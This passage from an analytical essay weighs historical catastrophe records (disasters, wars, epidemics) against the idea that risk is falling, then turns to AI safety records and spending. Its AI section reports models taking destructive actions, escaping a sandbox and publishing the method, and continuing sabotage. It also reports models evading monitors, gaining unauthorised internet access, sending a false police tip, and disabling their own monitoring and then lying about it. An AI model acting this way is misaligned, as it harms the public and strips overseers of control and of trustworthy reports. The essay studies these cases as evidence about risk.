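It is less clear whether losses have grown faster than the economy. Pielke calculates that they fell from about 0.25% of world output to less than 0.20% over 30 years in which the economy doubled, so losses in dollars could still have risen by up to 60%. *Economic growth and risk taking* (2013), which draws on Hallegatte's work, instead states that losses grow as fast as the economy or faster, in both rich and poor countries. Researchers also disagree about American hurricanes. Pielke finds that losses from them have declined relative to the economy,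 while *High-income does not protect against hurricane losses* finds that losses rise by a larger percentage than income per person.

Such trends are hard to establish because they depend heavily on a few very large disasters. According to *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025), the costliest 5% of floods, storms and temperature extremes in the European Union between 1980 and 2023 caused 64% of the losses, while the least costly 75% caused 7%. Starting a study a year or two earlier or later can add or remove one of the costliest disasters.

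Deaths a century ago were just as uneven. The 1931 floods in China killed about 3.7 million people, according to EM-DAT, which alone adds 370,000 a year to the average for that decade. Deaths have fallen since then in large part because such famines and floods ended, and much less because people are safer in ordinary storms. Comparing those years with 2020 also exaggerates the fall, because unusually few people died in disasters in 2020. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti alone killed far more.

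### Man-made disasters

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, α measures how strongly technology raises risk. For earthquakes it would be about zero, because better engineering doesn't make them stronger. For storms and heatwaves it would be above zero, because industry warms the climate, though protection against storms has so far improved faster than the danger has grown. Progress against natural disasters is therefore weak evidence about engineered pathogens or AI, where new knowledge can increase the danger as well as improve the defences.

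Man-made disasters are a closer comparison. Swiss Re's count of them includes major fires and explosions, plane crashes, shipwrecks, rail and mining accidents, collapsing buildings and terrorism. Conversable Economist (2023), an economics blog, reports that in Swiss Re's figures since 1970, deaths from man-made disasters are roughly a tenth of those from natural ones and have declined. Deaths from natural disasters show large spikes but no particular trend in this series. In 2022 man-made disasters killed just over 2,500 people.

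The number of man-made disasters has also fallen over the past decade or so, although the world has more factories, ships and flights than in 1970. People can remove the cause of a mine explosion, but not the cause of an earthquake. So technology doesn't always bring more disasters as it spreads, at least when accidents are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive. But Swiss Re's list excludes war. It also excludes epidemics, where a few enormous events cause most of the deaths.

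## Whether falling everyday losses say anything about rare catastrophes

Deaths at work and in most natural disasters come from events that happen every year. An existential catastrophe would be larger than any event on record, so progress against ordinary dangers supports the time of perils hypothesis only if that progress extends to the largest losses. Wars and epidemics are a better test because the largest have killed tens of millions of people.

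### When a typical year gets safer but the danger grows

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large events dominate the total. Suppose an industry kills 1,000 people in an ordinary year and also has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 100,000. The disaster risk adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, for a total of 2,000. Engineers then cut ordinary deaths to 200 a year and halve the chance of a disaster, but the plants grow so large that a disaster would kill a million people. Expected deaths rise to 5,200 a year (200 + 0.5% × 1,000,000).

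There is a 78% chance that the next 50 years will pass without a disaster. In that case, people would see deaths fall by four fifths, even though the expected loss had risen to 2.6 times its earlier level.

Nuclear power has a record somewhat like this. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied 174 accidents since 1946 and found that the yearly number of costly accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s. But the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused nearly 60% of the total damage from all 174.

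*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) illustrates heavy tails with people's heights. Suppose Americans had the same average height as now, but their heights varied the way the sizes of wars do. About 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone watching them walk past in random order could see only short people for a very long time and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

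Progress against small losses can still reduce large ones, depending on how it is achieved. If any accident might grow into a disaster, halving the number of accidents that start also halves the number of disasters. But if people only get better at containing small accidents, the largest may be as likely as before. For example, a levee may stop ordinary floods but not the worst one.

### Catastrophes since 1500

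In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted history's worst events using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt estimates a rate of about 0.2% a year for events that kill 10%, or a 5% chance in the next 25 years. He based this estimate on a curve fitted to the data, in which a death toll ten times as large is a tenth as likely.

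All the events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt argues that a technology's resemblance to these causes is a better reason to expect catastrophe than its novelty, since a great many inventions have not led to one. Engineered pathogens can copy themselves, as natural ones do. AI systems can also copy themselves, and might act together in pursuit of power as armies do.

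The world has been unusually calm since the 1950s. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity, while the second half had one of each. Steinhardt thinks the fall in famines may last, because people now produce and store food better. The fall in wars was probably due in large part to American dominance, which may be ending.

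Three such catastrophes in 50 years is far below the 16 of the previous half-century, but only somewhat below the average of about one a decade since 1500. The older records are incomplete, though. Catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better technology should have made rarer. If historians missed many early catastrophes, the true average is higher and the recent calm is more unusual than it looks.

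### The dispute over war

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. Much of the later dispute is about the "long peace" since 1945, during which the great powers have not fought another world war.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average, with wide variation, so several decades without one are weak evidence of change. Scaling each death toll to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years, because it raises the death tolls of ancient wars. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend either way and say the data neither support nor refute a lasting change.

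Clauset reached a similar result with better records of fewer wars. He studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it among the deadliest quarter. The first row of the table is calculated from his other totals.

| Period | Large wars between states | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
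| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The recent period looks much more peaceful than the era of the world wars, but only slightly more peaceful than the nineteenth century. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. In 62% of them, some stretch of 64 years had as few large wars as 1940–2003. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any century.

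This doesn't show that the risk was constant. At the average rate for the whole record, eight or nine large wars would have started between 1940 and 2003. If the risk had halved, about four would have. In either case, five could easily have started by chance. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) calculates that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

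Other researchers have looked for the dates at which the pattern of war changed. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, tested their method on artificial data with heavy tails, then applied it to two lists of wars without choosing any dates beforehand. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and less consistent ones around the 1830s and 1994. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. But the date is uncertain, as Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, found that 1939 and 1965 are also likely.

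These results are compatible with Clauset's table. The world was more peaceful after 1950 than between 1910 and 1950, but that doesn't mean it was much more peaceful than before 1910.

In *Only the Dead*, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reports that the typical rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He found no decline in how deadly wars are once they begin. The economist Michael Spagat accepts the first finding but calls the case for the second weak, partly because Braumoeller doesn't engage with the studies that found a break in 1950. Spagat also notes that Pinker describes an uneven, reversible decline, mostly since 1945, rather than a steady one over centuries.

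A fall in the number of new wars can lower the risk of catastrophe even if the deadliness of wars never changes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds that escalation is needed to explain the sizes of wars between states over the past 200 years. This implies that the largest wars are ordinary wars that kept growing, so fewer new wars should mean fewer very large ones. If the number of new wars halved and each was as likely to escalate as before, Clauset's 43% chance per century would fall to about 25%.

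The number of conflicts between states has risen recently. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted eight in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025, or roughly 3 in every 100,000. That rate is far lower than during the world wars, but an annual death toll is a poor guide to the chance that one of the eight conflicts will escalate.

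### Epidemics

The frequency of epidemics has changed much more clearly than their severity. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, and measures each one's intensity as the share of the world's population it killed per year. A single heavy-tailed curve fits the intensities across very different diseases and the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold.

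Marani and colleagues estimate that around 1918, an epidemic as intense as that year's influenza could be expected about once in 181 years. At the rate of new epidemics in 2000–2019, it could be expected about once in 880 years. This fivefold fall is consistent with the idea that progress against ordinary outbreaks also protects people from extreme ones. But the fall is partly an assumption, because they apply the distribution of intensities from older epidemics to the recent number of outbreaks. They left epidemics after 1945 out of that distribution because vaccines and treatments had begun to stop them. Modern medicine could make the true risk lower than their estimate, and engineered pathogens, which don't appear in a record of natural diseases, could make it higher.

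The risk could also rise again. Research they cite found that new diseases emerged more often between 1940 and 2000, partly because people were disturbing animal habitats. If the rate of emergence tripled, an epidemic like that of 1918 would be likely about once in 292 years. They estimate a 17% chance, over a 100-year lifetime, of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 would have been without lockdowns and other restrictions. That chance would rise to 44% if emergence tripled.

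These numbers are less reliable than they look. Marani and colleagues first estimated the lifetime chance at 38% and expected an epidemic like that of 1918 once every 400 years. A correction in March 2023 used the same historical records but changed both estimates by a factor of about two.

### How far the curves reach

The tails of the four data sets differ in heaviness. In each set, the chance of an event at least as large as x is roughly proportional to x^(−a) for large events, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The last two columns of the table follow from a.

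| Data | a | How often a tenfold larger event happens, compared with the smaller one | Expected deaths it adds, compared with the smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, wars between states | 0.53 | 30% as often | 3.0 times |
| Cirillo and Taleb, all conflicts | 0.67 | 22% as often | 2.2 times |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics | 0.71 | 19% as often | 1.9 times |
| Steinhardt, all catastrophes | 1 | 10% as often | the same |

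When a is below 1, each step up in size adds more expected deaths than the step before, so most of the expected loss comes from events about as large as the largest on record, or larger. The average of past events is then almost certain to be below the true average. Cirillo and Taleb correct for this by assuming only that no war can kill more people than are alive. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, they estimate a true average of 37 million deaths per conflict, compared with 18 million in the record.

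But we can't simply extend these curves to extinction. Steinhardt's would give a one in 5,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. That is about 17 times the upper limit on natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from how long our species has survived, and about 170 times their tighter limit of one in 870,000, which uses the survival of the whole genus Homo. So for the old causes of mass death, at least, the curve must fall more steeply before it reaches the whole population. The deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's list, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of the people then alive. Spagat makes a similar criticism of Braumoeller, who extends the curve for wars to sizes hundreds of times beyond the data and predicts annihilation.

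New weapons could straighten the curve again. Ancient Romans could not have started a war that reached Australia, as Cirillo and Taleb point out, but a modern war could reach everyone. The historical data aren't enough to determine how likely that is.

### What a quiet record proves

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 81 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant δ a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be exp(−81δ), which is 5% when δ is about 3.7% a year. So the record rules out, at 95% confidence, only a constant risk above 3.7% a year, a rate at which a nuclear war would come after 27 years on average.

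| Constant risk per year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 81 |
| 1% | 44% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 |

The number of years without a catastrophe needed to show that the risk has fallen is about three divided by the original yearly risk. Braumoeller uses similar reasoning for wars that engulf the whole international system, which have happened about twice a century over the past five centuries. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* explains that at this rate, a risk of 2% a year, the world would need about 150 years without such a war to establish a trend toward peace.

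Years without a catastrophe are still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone in 1945 thought that a nuclear risk of 1% a year and one of 0.1% a year were equally likely. After 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe, they should have lowered the probability of the higher figure from a half to about a third. That is a real change, but most of the doubt about which figure is right remains, even though one is ten times the other.

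Known crises can be more informative than the quiet years between them. Ord estimates that the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear war. Spread over the 81 years, that is an average risk of 0.13% to 0.86% a year from that crisis alone. The absence of nuclear war over that period is compatible with any risk in this range.

The record is even less useful for judging extinction risk, because survivors always look back on a past without extinction. If 100 civilizations each face a 20% risk of extinction per century, about 33 will be left after five centuries, and none of those will have an extinction in its past. If the 100 civilizations had faced almost no risk, nearly all of them would be left, with the same record.

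### Whether people pay extra to avoid many deaths at once

Perhaps people fear mass death so much that they would guard against it even if they had never experienced it. Economists call this catastrophe aversion, a preference for a lower chance of extreme losses when the expected number of deaths is the same. A catastrophe-averse person would rather accept 100 certain deaths than a 1% chance of 10,000.

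Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed surveys in which people made such choices for others, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show people preferring the gamble with the larger possible loss, three show aversion, and three are mixed. In one set of experiments, at least 70% of people chose the gamble whatever the numbers. The gamble offers some chance that nobody dies, while under the alternative a known number of people are certain to die.

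The answers also depend on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain one, but when the same results were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

These choices were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they may be a poor guide to what people would do about extinction. People can also have good reasons to prefer sharing a risk. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, they should all take the same one. Each person's chance of dying is the same either way, but flying together almost removes the chance that some will be left to grieve for the others.

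The argument from wealth doesn't depend on people being especially averse to catastrophes. A 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths a year, roughly 25 times the number who die in accidents at work. Someone who counted only expected deaths would spend far more on existential risk than the world does. But the review gives little reason to hope that catastrophe aversion will make up for the neglect that externalities cause.

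### Learning from failures that people survive

Ordinary dangers fell under conditions that helped people learn. Accidents happened repeatedly, so investigators could compare them. Most people survived, including those who had to fix the problem. Laws that made employers pay for injuries gave them a clear reason to prevent them. People also had time to make improvements. American coal mining took more than a century to cut its death rate by 97%.

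An existential catastrophe can happen only once, and nobody would survive to correct the mistake. The threat of liability is also weaker, since no court could make anyone pay afterwards. The time available to adjust varies. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk that has lasted eight decades, so governments have had that long to make them safer. A transition that takes only a few years leaves much less time for correction.

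Even so, people sometimes act before the worst happens. Governments agreed to limit CFCs before skin cancer deaths had made the danger obvious. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also acts on foresight, without needing an accident first. The record of ordinary accidents can't show how often real governments do this, because most of the changes that made work and flying safer came after people had died.

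Small failures and near misses can supply some of the missing experience. The Cuban Missile Crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a direct communications link in 1963. Near misses also help people estimate the hazard rate, which is the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that one becomes a disaster. Investigators can count near misses, but if the disaster has never happened, they have to judge the chance that one would cause it, and the estimate depends heavily on that judgment. If ten false alarms each have a 1% chance of starting a war, the total risk is about 10%, but if each has a 10% chance, the total is about 65%.

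Fixing one fault may also leave others. In November 1979, American missile-warning screens showed a training exercise as a real Soviet attack, and the military then moved its software tests to a separate site. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. Nuclear plant operators learned from decades of smaller accidents and had fewer of them, but the Fukushima accident still happened when a tsunami rose higher than the plant's defences.

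People can learn most about large failures from small ones when both begin the same way. An airline can learn from a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway because a fatal accident can start with the same mistake. A laboratory that studies minor leaks can learn how a deadly pathogen might escape, but not how quickly it would spread. If a danger appears only above some level of capability, years of harmless failures below that level provide little evidence about it.

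## What the record of AI systems shows so far

AI companies have begun to publish how often their systems misbehave, which is the start of an accident record like those for mining and flying. The record is short, and no AI system has yet caused anything close to a catastrophe. But it offers some evidence on whether AI is getting safer, as aircraft did, and whether people are spending more on safety as the danger becomes clearer.

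### Safer per task, riskier in total

The expected harm from AI misbehaviour in a year is the number of tasks people give to AI systems, multiplied by the share of tasks on which a system misbehaves and by the average harm when it does. Total harm can therefore rise even as the share falls, as with the machine that became ten times safer per use but killed more people because its use grew more than tenfold.

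Anthropic publishes a technical report, called a system card, with each major release of its Claude models. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic built a test of whether a model will do damage to get a job done. The model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It works under time pressure and has nobody to ask. Another AI model simulates the computer systems involved, so nothing real breaks. The model fails if it does something destructive, such as disrupting other people's work, or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe way to finish.

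Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, failed 25% of the time. Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of the time and Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to chart values listed in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page on an unofficial wiki. Destructive actions made up 0.3 percentage points of Mythos Preview's failure rate. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the failure rate fell by a factor of 31 in about five months. At the rate flying became safer, the same improvement would take about 45 years.

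Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview, its best-behaved model so far, probably also posed the greatest misalignment risk of any model it had released. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder and more dangerous climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and it often works in ways that are hard to check. People also give it more freedom and watch it less closely because it usually does well.

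Reckless incidents increased even though Mythos Preview was less prone to them than earlier models. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use, and partly to worse behaviour in early versions. A researcher asked one early version to stop a single test on a shared server, and it stopped everyone's similar tests despite warnings to be careful. In a separate test, a simulated user told an early version to try to break out of a sealed-off computer and message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

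Total risk would stay the same only if the number of tasks multiplied by the harm per failure grew 31-fold. Growth on that scale is plausible. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, which is at least a 26-fold increase in its share within one company.

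The tasks AI systems can complete are also getting longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the newest model completed in 30 hours. If a system has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of work, a 27-hour task goes wrong 2.7% of the time.

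Nobody has published figures for all three factors for the same systems over the same period, and the harm per failure is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's statement that total risk rose is therefore a judgement, but it is notable because a company has little commercial reason to call its new product the riskiest it has made.

### Later models

Misbehaviour hasn't fallen with every release. The table shows how Anthropic compared some of its 2026 models with earlier ones, and how it rated the risk that misalignment would lead to a catastrophe.

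| Model | Release | Behaviour in Anthropic's tests | Risk rating at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | About as good as Opus 4.5, with some kinds of misbehaviour more common | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview | April | Best so far | Probably the highest so far |
| Mythos 5 | June | Slightly worse than Mythos Preview | Very low |
| Opus 5 | July | Best so far on an automated audit | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
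| Mythos 5.1 | September | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |

The smaller Sonnet models also combine better behaviour with higher risk. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but rated it riskier than earlier Sonnet models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 is a weaker parallel. In *GPT 5.5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model about as well aligned as its predecessors and slightly riskier because it was better at acting on its own.

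According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August because recent incidents had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The change doesn't mean that Anthropic found its models had become worse. New information raised this estimate, whereas Ord's estimate of climate risk fell partly because scientists learned more.

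These ratings have no agreed scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Anthropic's November model, but describes the company's marginal risk assessments as "a function of vibes". He rejects the company's conclusion that the model is below a separate threshold for speeding up AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI already makes such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

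### Tests that models can recognise

A low failure rate in tests is reassuring only if a model behaves the same way in real use. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview, when asked, could tell records of real use from imitations 78% of the time. It never started sabotaging AI safety research on its own in their tests, but they warn that a model might behave differently if it knows it is being tested.

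The same testers also gave models a record in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. An early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the newer model, was worse on this measure, although such situations might be rare in real use.

Anthropic's regular tests also missed the most serious problem with the early versions. Those tests rarely imitated the long sessions on networked computers where the reckless behaviour appeared. The company says it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first used them internally.

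Shulman expects aligned AI systems to keep misaligned ones in check, and Anthropic already tries this on a small scale by having one Claude model read records of what others have done. In LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without the monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also switched to a stronger monitor. Mythos Preview had evaded the old monitor 15% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 evaded the new one 22% of the time when it didn't reason at length first and 14% when it did. Monitoring therefore improved about as much as the model's ability to evade it, and it would have to improve more than that for risk to fall.

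### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was testing the models' hacking skills with safeguards deliberately switched off, and that an error in another firm's test setup left the models connected to the internet. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. A later Anthropic assessment, which followed a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, covers four incidents of unauthorised access.

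In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case a Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, and the company found and reported it two months later.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most dated from May or June. One agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken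 OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

It's hard to get a trend from these cases because companies are looking harder and disclosing more. The count could rise even if behaviour improved, just as disaster records grew when officials began to include small floods. The damage was slight. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor.

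Disclosure lets companies learn from failures that people survive, which is how flying became safer. But aircraft engineers could usually fix a fault and expect it to stay fixed in the next aircraft. Anthropic warns that as AI models advance, it gets harder to improve monitoring and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. If so, each new generation of models needs more safety work than the last to be equally safe.

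### What society should spend

If the argument from wealth is right, rich societies will pay heavily to reduce a risk of this kind. US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses that figure to calculate that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

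In the model, a single moment of danger lies some years ahead, and until then people divide their income between consumption and safety. The best share to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones considers 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v to be cautious values. With these, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

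The full model lets each further dollar buy less safety. These are its main assumptions.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
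| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

Jones also sets γ at 2 and discounts the future by 1% a year. In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure of more than 8% that Leigh quotes is the average optimal spending across ten million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. If people also give future generations as much total weight as today's population, the average rises to 18.4%. If the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

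In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, either because the risk is very small or because money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if safety spending is five times less effective. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, so Jones gives nearly every possible value equal weight. The 8% is therefore a reasonable average over what people don't know, but weak evidence about what an extra billion dollars would achieve.

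The model also assumes that the danger comes once and then ends. It can show that a short dangerous period would justify large sacrifices, but it can't help decide whether the period will be short.

Jones points out that people have made such sacrifices before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. However, people who stayed at home were protecting themselves as well as others, while an AI company that delays a product mostly protects other people.

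In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley list measures the US government could fund, including better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They estimate that together these would cost under $400 billion over ten years, and assume they would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people.

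That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

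The figure of 0.1 points is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and they argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package would break even at about 0.06 points, so the cautious version leaves little room for error.

Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year. Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States, more than 2,000 times as much. In his baseline case, spending as much as Shulman and Thornley's whole package would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what they expect. His total is still higher because his planner keeps spending until another dollar isn't worth it, while they count only the cost of specific projects. Nobody has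 yet listed AI safety projects that could use trillions of dollars.

### What society does spend

Actual spending is far below either figure. The only spending Shulman and Thornley cite is $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. AI companies also pay for safety research, but they generally don't publish the cost, so there is no reliable total. Even if the world now spent $10 billion a year on AI safety, a hundred times Ord's 2020 estimate of spending on all existential risks, that would be about 0.03% of American GDP.

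These figures leave out the income that companies give up when they delay or restrict a product, but that income would have to be hundreds of billions of dollars a year to equal even 1% of American GDP.

In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh adds a political reason for the gap. When prevention works, nothing dramatic happens, so a government that improves AI oversight has no visible success to show voters, unlike one that responds to a disaster.

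### Whether demand for safety is rising

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls don't show how much income people would give up for more caution, or whether they want it because they are richer or because they are more afraid. Americans have become only slightly richer since 2023, while AI has become far more capable, so any recent rise in concern is probably a response to the danger rather than to wealth.

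Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI systems. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

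These three laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and the penalties are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Workplace deaths began their long decline when the law made employers pay for each injury, but none of these laws makes AI developers pay for each injury their systems cause.

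Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A third, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

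*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newly released models. The experts surveyed for the report gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034.

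Companies have also held models back. Because Mythos Preview is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic limited it to vetted partners so that they could repair their systems first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since built a model that is more capable than Mythos 5 and doesn't plan to release it. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release.

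Not releasing a model reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it doesn't protect anyone from the model's own misbehaviour inside the company. All the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions that Anthropic was using internally or had shared with a few outside testers. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Demand for safety seems to be rising, and it has begun to produce laws. In the planner model, people a century from now give up 60% of possible consumption for safety. In the version with AI-driven growth, they have about ten years to reach that level. So far, safety measures in the United States have mostly consisted of paperwork.

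### What forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel gave answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

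| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, median expert | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow progress, median expert | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

These are cumulative chances, so they rise even if the hazard rate falls. Of 100 worlds with rapid progress, 95 reach 2050 without an AI catastrophe and 90 reach 2100 without one. Five of the 95 therefore have one between 2050 and 2100, which is a hazard rate of about 0.11% a year. The same calculation gives the other rates.

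| Implied hazard rate per year | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.22% | 0.02% |
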